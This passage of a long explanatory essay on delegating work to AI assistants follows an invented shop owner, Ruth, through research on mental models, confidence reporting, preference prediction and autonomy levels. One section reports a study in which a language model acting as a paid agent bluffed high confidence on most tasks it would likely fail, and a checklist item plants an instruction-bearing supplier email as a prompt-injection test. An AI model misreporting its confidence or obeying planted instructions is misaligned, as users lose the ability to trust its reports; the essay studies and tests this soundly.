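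A readable list is still easy to approve without thinking. "Prefers to stay with existing suppliers" looks right to Ruth until she sees that it rests on six renewals with a man who once did her a favour. It would help to show the remark or event behind each entry, its date, the kind of task it applies to and whether Ruth said it or the assistant inferred it. The ledger that Chen and colleagues added to their agents recorded part of this. Ruth won't check a hundred entries every week, so the assistant should raise an entry when it is about to affect a decision: "I have you down as wanting to stay with this supplier. Is that still true now that he's selling?" The assistant can use the same calculation as before to decide whether to ask, and with a year's supply of glass at stake, the question is worth Ruth's time.

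An assistant may repeat an inference after the user deletes it. If Ruth removes the note about staying with suppliers, the assistant may draw the same conclusion next month from the old renewal letters still in her mailbox. To make the correction last, the assistant has to replace the note with a record that Ruth rejected the inference and when she did so.

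## How a person learns what an AI system will do

Ruth can now correct what the assistant has stored about her, but she still has to guess what it will do when a supplier slips a new clause into a contract or a customer threatens to sue. She might go by its instructions for use, its results so far, how sure it sounds, what its makers have published or what it tells her about itself. Several of these are less reliable than they look.

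### Knowing how to use a system and knowing how it works

Researchers distinguish a functional mental model, which covers how to use a system, from a structural one, which also covers how it works. Ruth has a functional model if she knows where the drafts appear and how to give a standing instruction. She would also need to know how the system works to have a structural model, for example that a language model writes each draft by continuing the text it is given, and that other software chooses which of her old emails the model receives before it writes.

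People who know how a system works are sometimes better at supervising it. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who only knew the controls. Rismani and colleagues expected to find the same with an AI writing assistant.

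Researchers asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter for a customer service job in up to 20 minutes. Half first watched a four-minute video on using the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model produces the suggestions, how software filters them and how the writer's own text changes them. Pressing the Tab key brought up to five suggestions, and the researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two out of every five.

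The people who saw the longer video did better on questions about how the system worked, but their finished letters had more errors per word. The difference was moderate, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and tended to find the assistant easier to use. The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and their letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

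Rismani and colleagues tentatively suggest that the explanation made the system seem more competent and so led people to trust it too much. The evidence for this is weak. Each group had only 24 people, the analysis of accepted mistakes was exploratory, and the difference in ease of use disappears after correcting for multiple comparisons. An earlier pilot with eight people found the opposite pattern, in which flawed suggestions made up 11% of those accepted after the longer video and 22% after the shorter one. The group that saw the shorter video also had more native English speakers (67% against 42%), which may have improved its finished letters, although the researchers found no sign that it affected which suggestions people accepted.

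Even so, the result makes sense given what the longer video taught. Someone can know that a language model continues text without knowing that two suggestions in five contain a mistake. The logic of cruise control is more useful to a driver, who can work out from it when the car won't slow down. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) divides mental models differently, into how to use a tool, when to use it and what it can do. Ruth's decisions about delegation depend mostly on the last two. She can manage without knowing what a language model is if she knows that this one misreads notice periods. The cover-letter study measured how people supervised single suggestions, so it can't settle which kind of knowledge predicts good delegation. It is still a reason not to count a general lesson in how AI works as preparation.

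Knowing what the system can access is one kind of structural knowledge that clearly does matter. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, give the example of a programmer who mistakenly believes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to ignore. The programmer may send sensitive data to an outside company as a result. Ruth could make the same mistake by moving her bank letters into a mail folder called "Private" and assuming that the assistant won't read them.

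Sanchez and colleagues also complain that researchers measure mental models in too many different ways for the results to be compared. Some interview people, some ask for drawings, and others ask people to predict what the system will do. For delegation, prediction seems the most useful measure, because Ruth could describe the assistant well and still be wrong about what it will do with the next invoice.

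### Generalising from a few successes

Ruth bases most of her expectations on what she has seen the assistant do. This works fairly well with people because their skills tend to come together. A bookkeeper who can explain a break clause can surely count back ninety days from a renewal date, but an AI system might explain the clause perfectly and get the date wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how well it will answer another. These inferences were predictable, but the models' abilities didn't always match them. As a result, when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the tasks people choose to give them.

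An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose Ruth has ten kinds of task. A weak assistant can do five of them and fails so plainly at the rest that she gives it only those five. A stronger one can do eight, including some that look very hard, so she gives it all ten. If each success adds 1 point and each mistake subtracts 10, the weak assistant scores 5 and the strong one scores -12. The strong assistant does more harm only because Ruth can't tell which two tasks not to give it. The study covered generalisation from a single question, and people may have learned more about these systems since 2024.

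Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) followed people's expectations from one task to the next in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks, in varying order. The researchers had scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

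Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task into the next. When someone's final estimate on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next was about 3 points higher. For example, someone who finished the picture questions at 90% would start the grammar task about 12 points higher than someone who finished at 50%.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. The participants dealt with the same AI each time and could not have known that its scripted scores were unrelated. Someone who has watched a system fail at travel planning has some reason to be wary of it on other tasks. Carrying an opinion over becomes a problem mainly when the person is slow to correct it.

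The participants were slow to correct it. The researchers compared each change in a person's estimate with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would recommend:

change = (outcome − current estimate) / (n<sub>0</sub> + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers seen so far. The term n<sub>0</sub> expresses how firmly the person held their starting estimate as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Suppose Ruth starts at 70%, as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers, and the first answer is wrong. The formula gives (0 − 0.7) / (9 + 1), or −0.07, so she should drop to 63%. Participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as the formula gives, which would leave her between 66% and 67%.

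The researchers calculated n<sub>0</sub> by asking people beforehand how they would change their estimate after a right answer and after a wrong one. People changed their estimates about half as much as their own forecasts implied. Careless forecasts could explain some of the shortfall, since errors in n<sub>0</sub> can also make people seem to update more slowly than they do, but the figure stayed close to half when the researchers screened out poor answers in several ways.

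People acted on these estimates, letting the AI answer more often the more accurate they thought it was. Confidence in their own ability made them delegate less, even when their estimate of the AI was the same. This could be a problem for Ruth, who writes to customers well but finds contracts baffling. She will be most tempted to hand over the contracts, where she is also least likely to notice a mistake.

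People who scored higher on AI literacy were more optimistic about the assistant before they had seen it do anything. Like the cover-letter study, this suggests that general knowledge about AI can raise people's expectations without showing them where a particular system fails. Feedback also comes more slowly in real delegation than it did in the experiment. For example, Ruth may not find out about a missed notice period until the bill arrives in June.

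### How sure the system sounds

If a system's stated confidence showed Ruth which answers to doubt, she would depend less on her own generalisations. Confidence can help her in two separate ways, through calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the stated confidence matches the results, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination means that the system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and gives 80% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help Ruth decide which contracts to read herself.

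Readers use the wording of a model's answer to judge how confident to be in it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares readers' confidence with the model's internal confidence. Across three language models, people's confidence after reading an explanation was generally less well calibrated than the model's. The gap narrowed considerably but did not close when the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

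So a system may hold useful information about its own uncertainty that its wording doesn't convey. A provider can address this by making the wording match the model's internal confidence. Ruth can't see that confidence herself. She can ask for a percentage, but the model generates it as part of its answer, and it may not match the internal figure. Better wording helps only if the system has no reason to exaggerate.

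### When misreporting confidence pays

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that earns a fee every time a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user then decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself.

Suppose a finished task is worth £100 to Ruth. Doing it herself always works but costs £40 of her time, which leaves her £60 better off. Delegating costs £10, so with a chance of success p she can expect to gain 100p − 10 pounds. That is more than £60 only if p is above 0.7. From an honest report, she would learn whether the task's chance of success was above or below 0.7.

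Ruth doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or strategic. A strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees. Ruth sees how a task turns out only if she delegates it. If she assumed that every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when a task failed after a report of high confidence. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose nothing. Fully honest reporting is therefore never an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone) in the two-round game that Arghal and colleagues solve.

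How much the agent exaggerates depends on its reputation and its patience. Take a user who delegates only after a high report, and an agent whose reputation would not survive a failure. Let δ be the weight it gives to the fee today and 1 − δ the weight it gives to the next one. Bluffing on a hard task gains it δ times the fee. If the task succeeds with probability ρ, it fails with probability 1 − ρ, and the agent then loses the next fee. It will bluff on every hard task if

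δ > (1 − δ)(1 − ρ)

When an agent has a 15% chance of success on hard tasks, the break-even value of δ, which measures its patience, is about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. But if the user trusts the agent enough to forgive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. This is bad for Ruth, because a year of good service would make her that forgiving.

An agent can also benefit from reporting too little confidence, but only in unusual circumstances. The user must believe that honest agents are in the minority and must treat low confidence as at least as good a sign as high confidence. Agents also have a reason to discourage a user from assigning them tasks they expect to fail, because she learns nothing about them from tasks they never attempt.

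Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and almost never understated its confidence on the others. In cases where the theory predicts that the agent will bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on about 72% of them, apparently because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate and how secure its reputation was.

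They also gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had it estimate its chance of being right. They recorded its confidence both when they asked for it directly and when the model was playing the game.

| | Asked directly | Playing the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| How much more confident it was when right than when wrong, in percentage points | 28.5 | 13.9 |
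| Accuracy when it claimed at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The middle row of the table matters most for delegation. If a system exaggerates everything by the same amount, Ruth can subtract that amount, but she can't recover a distinction that the system has stopped making. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reporting in the simpler version of the game would destroy 68% of what a trusting user could gain by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% comes from missing information that even a fully informed sceptic could not recover.

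The users in these calculations were mathematical rules, and the game supplied the incentive to exaggerate, so the results don't show that an assistant sold on a flat subscription behaves the same way. But Arghal and colleagues point out that such a motive can arise without anyone designing it, since training on human approval can also encourage manipulative behaviour. Before relying on the assistant's "I'm confident about this one", Ruth should find out whether the provider earns more when she delegates more. She could also record how often such claims turn out to be true.

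### Learning by working together

A person might learn more about a system by working alongside it than from its reports, especially if the system is also learning about the person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. A person and an AI agent shared a small kitchen, where they made burgers to order under a time limit and tried not to block each other.

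The researchers switched the agent's theory-of-mind module on or off. When it was on, a language model regularly reviewed what the person had been doing, wrote a short description of their habits (for example, that they usually dealt with the most urgent order first), and suggested how the agent should adapt. The researchers also varied who could send messages: both sides, only the person, only the agent, or neither. Each person played three games with each version of the agent, without knowing whether the module was on. The analysis covered 68 people.

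The module made no significant difference to the teams' best scores. Without messages, they averaged 177 points with the module off and 181 with it on. When both sides could send messages, the averages were 164 and 165, the lowest of the four groups. But people felt that the agent with the module understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation, and that they understood it very slightly better.

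In an earlier check with a scripted partner, the module raised the average score from about 116 to 136. People's ability to adapt may explain the difference. When the agent gets in the way, a scripted cook carries on with its routine, whereas a person walks around the agent and starts on the lettuce, which makes up for much of what the simpler agent lacks.

In the card-sorting experiment by Callaghan and colleagues, people taught better but were not measurably more confident that the learner had understood them. In the kitchen experiment, people felt better understood but did not score higher. If Ruth comes to feel that the assistant understands her, she has learned something about how pleasant it is to work with, but she should still check the contracts.

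Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, and many said that messages were extra work. They judged the agent by what it did, and concluded that it understood them if it took on a job they weren't already doing. Ruth has more time than a player with a pan burning, so written explanations should be less of a burden to her. She may still learn more from reading twenty of the assistant's drafts than from twenty notices that it has drafted something.

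### Published rules

Experience only covers situations that have already come up. For others, Ruth could read what the company says its model should do. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Under both documents, a model that receives conflicting instructions should broadly give most weight to the company that trained it, then to businesses that build products on it, then to the person using the product.

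The ranking matters to Ruth if she bought her assistant from an accounting software firm that uses another company's model, because the firm's standing instructions will usually take priority over hers when they conflict. For example, she might tell the assistant to compare every supplier when the firm has told it to recommend the firm's partners. She would do well to ask the firm about this before she delegates any purchasing to the assistant.

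A specification also gives Ruth something to hold the company to. If it includes a rule that the model should not deceive people, she can expect her assistant not to tell the glass supplier that she has no other quotes when she has two. But she can't tell from such a general rule how the assistant will handle the supplier's question.

These documents describe intended behaviour, and training may not produce it. To test how closely a model follows a rule, researchers can write a range of situations in which the rule applies, decide in advance what would count as following it, and run each situation several times. Situations in which two rules conflict are especially useful because they show which one the model prioritises. For instance, an assistant that is meant to be helpful to Ruth and honest with her supplier might be able to save her £200 by telling the supplier a small lie.

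Even a good result for the underlying model would not establish how Ruth's product behaves, because the seller adds its own instructions, memory and tools. Ruth can use the published rules to decide what to test in the product she bought.

### Asking the system about itself

A person can also ask the AI system itself. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model can help people understand it much as a good teacher would. In this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative in explaining itself over several turns of conversation, and it keeps track of what the person knows or has misunderstood so that it can adapt the explanation.

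This could suit Ruth much better than a manual. An assistant that explained itself well could correct her belief that it knows about her phone calls, or warn her, without being asked, that it can't open the scanned contracts in one of her folders. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model end such a conversation by writing a summary for the person to check and correct.

They have not tested their proposal in an experiment. They expect it to be hard to evaluate, because the person's questions and misunderstandings shape the explanation and no two conversations will go the same way.

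More seriously, the explanation comes from the system it is supposed to explain. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour and may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people successfully. They think methods that examine a model's internal workings may be better suited to high-stakes uses. They also imagine a combined approach, unavailable to Ruth, in which researchers alter parts of a model while questioning it and compare its explanations with what they see happening inside.

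A system can also be wrong about itself without any deception. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth, "I always check with you before paying more than £500." That may accurately describe a setting, or it may be a plausible sentence about what careful assistants do, written by a model with no such setting. Ruth can't tell which from the sentence alone, but she can treat it as a prediction and test it by giving the assistant a £510 invoice, with payments switched off, to see whether it asks.

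An assistant can also create a smaller problem by adapting to its listener. If it infers that Ruth dislikes technical detail, it may leave out a detail she needs. It helps to ask for specific facts, such as which folders the assistant can read and what it does if she doesn't reply, rather than for a general description of how it works.

### Probing an unfamiliar system

Before Ruth connects a new assistant to anything important, she could spend an afternoon testing it on work whose correct results she already knows. She should keep its sending and payment features switched off throughout.

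1. List what the assistant can read, change and spend, then check the list. She could put a harmless note in the "Private" folder and ask the assistant a question that only the note would answer.

2. Collect old examples of each kind of work she might delegate, and judge each kind separately. A short run of successes proves less than it seems to. If the assistant got 26% of contracts wrong, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting ten in a row right.

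3. Write down a prediction for each example before running it. Wrong predictions show her where her mental model is faulty, and she will find it harder to tell herself afterwards that she knew all along.

4. Look for the edge of its competence by making the examples gradually harder. She could start with a contract that states its end date, then try one that gives notice in working days, one where a later letter changes the term, and one with the notice page missing. The missing page matters most, because the right response is to say that there isn't enough information. She should include some tasks that look easy as well, since a system's weak points may not be where a person's would be.

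5. Run the difficult examples again in a new conversation and with different wording. If the notice date changes when she rephrases the question, one correct answer shows very little.

6. Ask how confident it is each time, and compare its confidence on the right answers with its confidence on the wrong ones. If the two are about the same, she should ignore what it says about its confidence and decide for herself what to check.

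7. Set up a conflict. She could add an email from an invented supplier that tells the assistant to confirm a renewal immediately, after she has told it to confirm nothing without her. Then she can see whose instruction it follows, and whether it mentions the email to her at all.

She should keep the examples and her predictions, because she will need to run them again whenever the provider changes the model.

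## Testing whether an AI system can choose as the person would

Ruth can test whether the assistant reads notice dates correctly because every contract has a correct date. But many decisions she wants to delegate have no correct answer apart from the one she would choose. For example, only she can say whether it is worth paying 8% more to keep a courier who never breaks the glass. To find out whether the assistant would choose as she does, she has to compare its decisions with hers on cases where neither has seen the other's answer.

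### A held-out test

Software can score well on examples it has already seen just by reproducing them, so researchers hold back some of their data and test on that. Ruth can do the same with her own decisions.

1. Pick one kind of decision and collect real cases. Ruth could use the next 40 renewals that come up. Old ones would be quicker to collect, but her replies to them are in the mailbox, so she would have to block the assistant's access to those first.

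2. Give the assistant the information it would have in normal use. If Ruth decides partly because of a phone call that it knows nothing about, the mismatch is a fair warning about delegating that decision.

3. Decide separately. Ruth writes down her choice before she looks at the assistant's, and the assistant doesn't see hers. Both should be able to answer "not sure", and she should count those answers separately.

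4. Count the matches, and write next to each mismatch what it would have cost.

5. A few weeks later, decide the same cases again without looking at the first answers. This measures how consistent Ruth is.

6. Use new cases after any correction. If she changes the assistant's notes because of a mismatch, the old cases can't show whether the change helps with anything else.

Suppose the two of them give definite answers every time and match on 34 of the 40 cases, or 85%. Forty cases is a small sample, so the assistant's long-run rate could be quite different. A standard way to estimate the range is the 95% Wilson interval:

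(p + z²/(2n) ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)]) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.85, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 71% to 93%. The assistant might choose differently from Ruth as rarely as about once in fourteen times or as often as nearly three times in ten.

### How consistent the person is

Ruth won't always agree with herself either. On a busy day she might renew a subscription that she would cancel on a quiet one. Suppose her second answers match her first in 36 of the 40 cases, or 90%. Dividing the assistant's 85% agreement by her 90% gives a normalised score of about 94%. This score allows for the choices that Ruth makes differently from one month to the next, which no system could be expected to predict.

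A normalised score can exceed 100%, and a score of 94% doesn't mean that 94% of the choices were right. Suppose Ruth has a settled preference in every case but departs from it at random about 5.3% of the time. Her two sets of answers would agree about 90% of the time, since they differ only when she slips in one and not the other. An assistant that knew her settled preferences perfectly would match 94.7% of her first answers, and dividing that by 90% gives a normalised score of 105%.

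### Whether to check or delegate

Suppose Ruth loses 20 units on average from a wrong renewal and 2 units from checking one of the assistant's decisions, and that checking catches every error. At 85% agreement, she would lose an average of 0.15 × 20 = 3 units per decision by letting the assistant act unchecked, so she should check. At 95% agreement, she would lose only 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, so she should let it act. She breaks even at an error rate of 2/20 = 10%, or 90% agreement.

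Her interval of 71% to 93% includes the break-even point of 90%, so 40 cases are too few to show whether checking is worthwhile. She should keep checking for now, because her best estimate favours it and each check adds a test case, provided she still decides first. If agreement stayed at 85%, she would need about 140 cases for the whole interval to fall below the break-even point.

She should use the plain 85% in this calculation. The normalised 94% would put the loss at about 1.1, and she would stop checking when she shouldn't. Some of the six mismatches may not matter to her, because she could have chosen either way, but she can find those by looking at which cases she answered differently the second time.

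The calculation also treats every error as equally expensive, so the average can mislead her. Five mismatches in 100 decisions give 95% agreement, whatever they cost her. If all five are magazine subscriptions that cost her 5 each, she loses 25. If one of them is instead a three-year contract for the card terminal that costs her 500, she loses 520.

Testing can't do much about errors like the one with the card terminal. When an error costs 500 and a check costs 2, checking is worthwhile unless the error rate is below 0.4%. Ruth would need about 750 matches in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, and she may sign only two such contracts a year. She should read all of those contracts herself, and test the assistant on decisions that come up often enough to measure its error rate.

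High agreement can also come from cases that nearly everyone would decide the same way. If Ruth renewed 32 of her 40 contracts, an assistant that always renewed would score 80% without knowing anything about her. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* includes a scenario in which patients imagined having a stroke and chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, while someone close to them predicted the choice. The predictions were 96% accurate, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been 97.5% accurate.

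Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce, given how often each side says yes. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For the stroke drug, kappa was only 0.18. It was never higher in the study's four scenarios, although raw agreement across them averaged 76.5%.

### Agents that people helped to build

People who have helped to build an agent may feel they already know how well it represents them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK on agents that would express their views about home energy. Each person completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, responded to three energy scenarios and then saw the agent's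 responses. If these differed too much from the person's own, software revised the description using what the person had just said, and the agent responded again.

Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about new scenarios. Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. They hadn't seen the agents' new answers. Some agents took the same side as their person every time, and others almost never did. The agents expressed stronger opinions than the people did, and they never chose a neutral answer, though people sometimes did.

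One scenario proposed slowing down electric-car charging when there was little renewable power. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent was the one in favour. People worried about needing the car in a hurry. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents wrote about their "core values" and the benefits to the grid.

The agents did best on questions where the participants mostly agreed. A generic answer would also do well on those questions, but a participant who saw only their own agent couldn't have known that.

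Fell argues that taking part can work as an "overtrust engine", which raises people's trust while hiding the mismatches. People see a few tests that nearly all end well, and they tend to like what they have helped to make. They also accept general statements as personal ones (the Barnum effect) and warm to answers that make them look considerate. One participant wanted discounted energy for poorer households to depend on when they used it, partly so that people wouldn't watch television all day. When the agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change their habits, the participant said the agent had captured everything they would want.

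The study shows how the tests could mislead people. When an agent got a scenario wrong, it retried the same scenario with the answer added to the agent's description, so a match showed very little about how it would answer new ones. For example, one person opposed discounted tariffs for poorer households, and the software added this to the agent's description. The agent then opposed a new proposal involving such a tariff, but the person was neutral about it.

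The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that helping to make the agent caused the trust. People might have been just as pleased with an agent that someone else had made for them. Some of the students Wang and Goel interviewed found truth in false profiles they hadn't helped write. The study's participants also never answered the same scenarios twice, so some of the mismatches may reflect their changing views on an unfamiliar subject.

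A better test would randomly assign people either to help build their agent or to receive one researchers made from the same survey. Everyone would then predict how many of their answers to 40 new questions their agent would match. If those who helped overestimated by more, that would support Fell's claim. A third group could unknowingly receive a stranger's agent, to measure how much the Barnum effect alone contributes.

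The fact that ten of the 12 people were very satisfied is poor evidence that the agents were accurate. Satisfaction also did not correspond to results in Project Deal, an experiment in which AI agents traded on people's behalf. Ruth should score the assistant on new cases before she decides how well it knows her.

### An AI proxy for medical decisions

In advance care planning, people record which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) ran four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 40 or over. The participants trained an AI system called ACPAgent to make such decisions for them. They told it what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from their care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer.

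They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of an illness with the family disagreeing. In each, they decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. After that, they saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their choices and comments went into the agent's instructions for the next round.

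Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), which Sim and colleagues describe as surprising. But the choices participants had made before seeing the agent's recommendation matched it in only 56 cases, or about 75%. In the other nine cases of agreement, a person had chosen the opposite and then said that the agent's decision was what they would want. The 75% is the result of the held-out test, and it isn't much better than giving all 15 people the group's most common answer to each scenario, which would have matched 53 of the 75 choices.

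The nine changes of mind needn't be mistakes, because some participants were new to advance care planning and the agent's reasons may have helped them form a view. One said the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". Another complained that it was too agreeable and should have challenged him. Sim and colleagues conclude that the participants and the agent influenced each other, which seems right. Agreement after the explanation is therefore a poor measure of whether the agent already knew what the person wanted.

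People's readiness to accept recommendations that differ from their own choices also affects how well a check works. Participants objected to ten of the 19 mismatches and accepted the other nine. Suppose Ruth checks each decision by reading the assistant's choice and reasons, and accepts its errors at the same rate. At 85% agreement, she would still lose 2 on each check, plus an average of 9/19 × 3, or about 1.4, from the errors she missed. The total of 3.4 is more than the 3 she would lose by not checking at all. She can avoid much of this problem by making her own choice before she reads the assistant's.

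### How well relatives predict

When a patient can't decide and has left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a relative. Researchers test relatives' predictions much as they test an AI system's. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies in which patients chose treatments in imagined scenarios and 2,595 relatives or other representatives independently predicted those choices. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which representatives were right 68% of the time. Representatives the patient had picked did no better than the legal next of kin.

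In a 1997 study listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, relatives were right 63% of the time overall, but their accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand improves predictions. The review that reported 68% accuracy found no significant benefit from earlier conversations, while a 1994 study on the same list linked them to markedly better predictions. According to *I Wish I Knew*, their only apparent effect may be that relatives less often say they don't know. If so, the conversations make people more willing to predict but no more accurate, as the interviews may have done for the energy agents.

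ACPAgent's 75% and the relatives' 68% don't show that the agent is the better proxy, because the scenarios were different and the agent had just received each person's goals in writing. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) makes a fairer comparison, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its three models predicted whether a person would want CPR and were right up to 70.6% of the time. All three, including a simple one that used only demographic data, did better than the partners of the same people.

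This is still a lot of errors for a life-or-death decision. Predicting from demographics also faces a moral objection. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* holds that a patient's own values should guide the decision, rather than correlations across a population. To meet this sort of objection, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a predictor that would learn from material by or about the individual patient. They have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

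They also accept that nobody could fully validate it. Doctors can't ask the patient at the time, and a patient who recovers may no longer want what they would have wanted before. The best available substitute is to test predictions on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. Testing is much easier in Ruth's case, since she can always say what she would have done.

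### Digital twins

The most ambitious tests use digital twins, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes as models that researchers build from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported a well-known early test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults about their lives for around two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and predicted the person's answers to a long-running national survey of attitudes.

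The original 2024 version of the paper became known for a figure of 85%. Earp and colleagues cite this as the model's accuracy, but it is a normalised score. Results from a later revision show that the difference matters. These results come from Claude Opus 5.5 and also cover twins that had read the person's answers to other survey questions.

| Source of the prediction | Matched the person's answers | Normalised score |
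|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The best twin scored 92%, where 100% means matching the person's own consistency. Giving everyone the same popular answer scores 75%, so the twin closed about two-thirds of the gap. This is a real achievement, though the twin still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

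Park and colleagues also had people play games in which they decided how much money to share or risk, with real payments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins' predictions were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Two hours of interview and a long survey did not help predict what someone would do with money, and decisions about money are much of what Ruth wants to delegate.

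Twins can also do badly outside the subjects they have information about. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. The twins used GPT-4.1 and had access to all the earlier answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.748 for accuracy. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

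The detailed information did help the twins to rank people, although the correlation with real answers was only about 0.20. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve while accuracy doesn't. Suppose one person rates their feeling of lacking control at 2 out of 7 and another at 4. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A fuller model might predict 3 and 5, which ranks them correctly but is still one point off for each person. A market researcher could use the correct ranking, but Ruth needs the assistant to predict her own answer correctly.

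Better models may have fixed part of this. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to those of the generic model than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues checked for the same fault on the attitude survey. Their best twins matched the person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time, so they had captured something specific to that person. The two studies asked different questions, which probably explains some of their disagreement. The interviews gave the answer to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Ruth's mailbox may be as informative about paper suppliers but contain nothing about what she would do if a customer sued.

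More examples of her decisions may not help either. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models were given 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, and predicted that person's other choices little or no better than without them. Simple statistical models trained on the same 20 choices did much better, and one was right up to 82% of the time, so the choices contained useful information that the language models didn't use well.

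Ruth should therefore include a simple rule in her test, such as "renew unless the price has gone up by more than 5%". If the rule matches as many of her 40 choices as the assistant does, she could tell the assistant to follow it and would know in advance what the assistant was supposed to do.

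## How trust grows and authority is extended

Suppose the assistant does better than the simple rule on Ruth's 40 renewals. She now has to decide how much of the work to hand over. She can have the assistant suggest a renewal, carry it out after she approves, carry it out unless she objects, or carry it out alone and leave a record. Each stage saves her more time than the one before but gives her less chance to catch a mistake.

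### The stages

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants permission for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, but can't steer the agent.

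| Stage | What the assistant does about a £90 software renewal | If Ruth doesn't reply | Closest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Recommends renewing and leaves the rest to her | Nothing happens | Operator |
| Acting after approval | Fills in the renewal and waits for her to say yes | Nothing happens | Approver |
| Acting unless stopped | Tells her it will renew on Friday | It renews | Between approver and observer |
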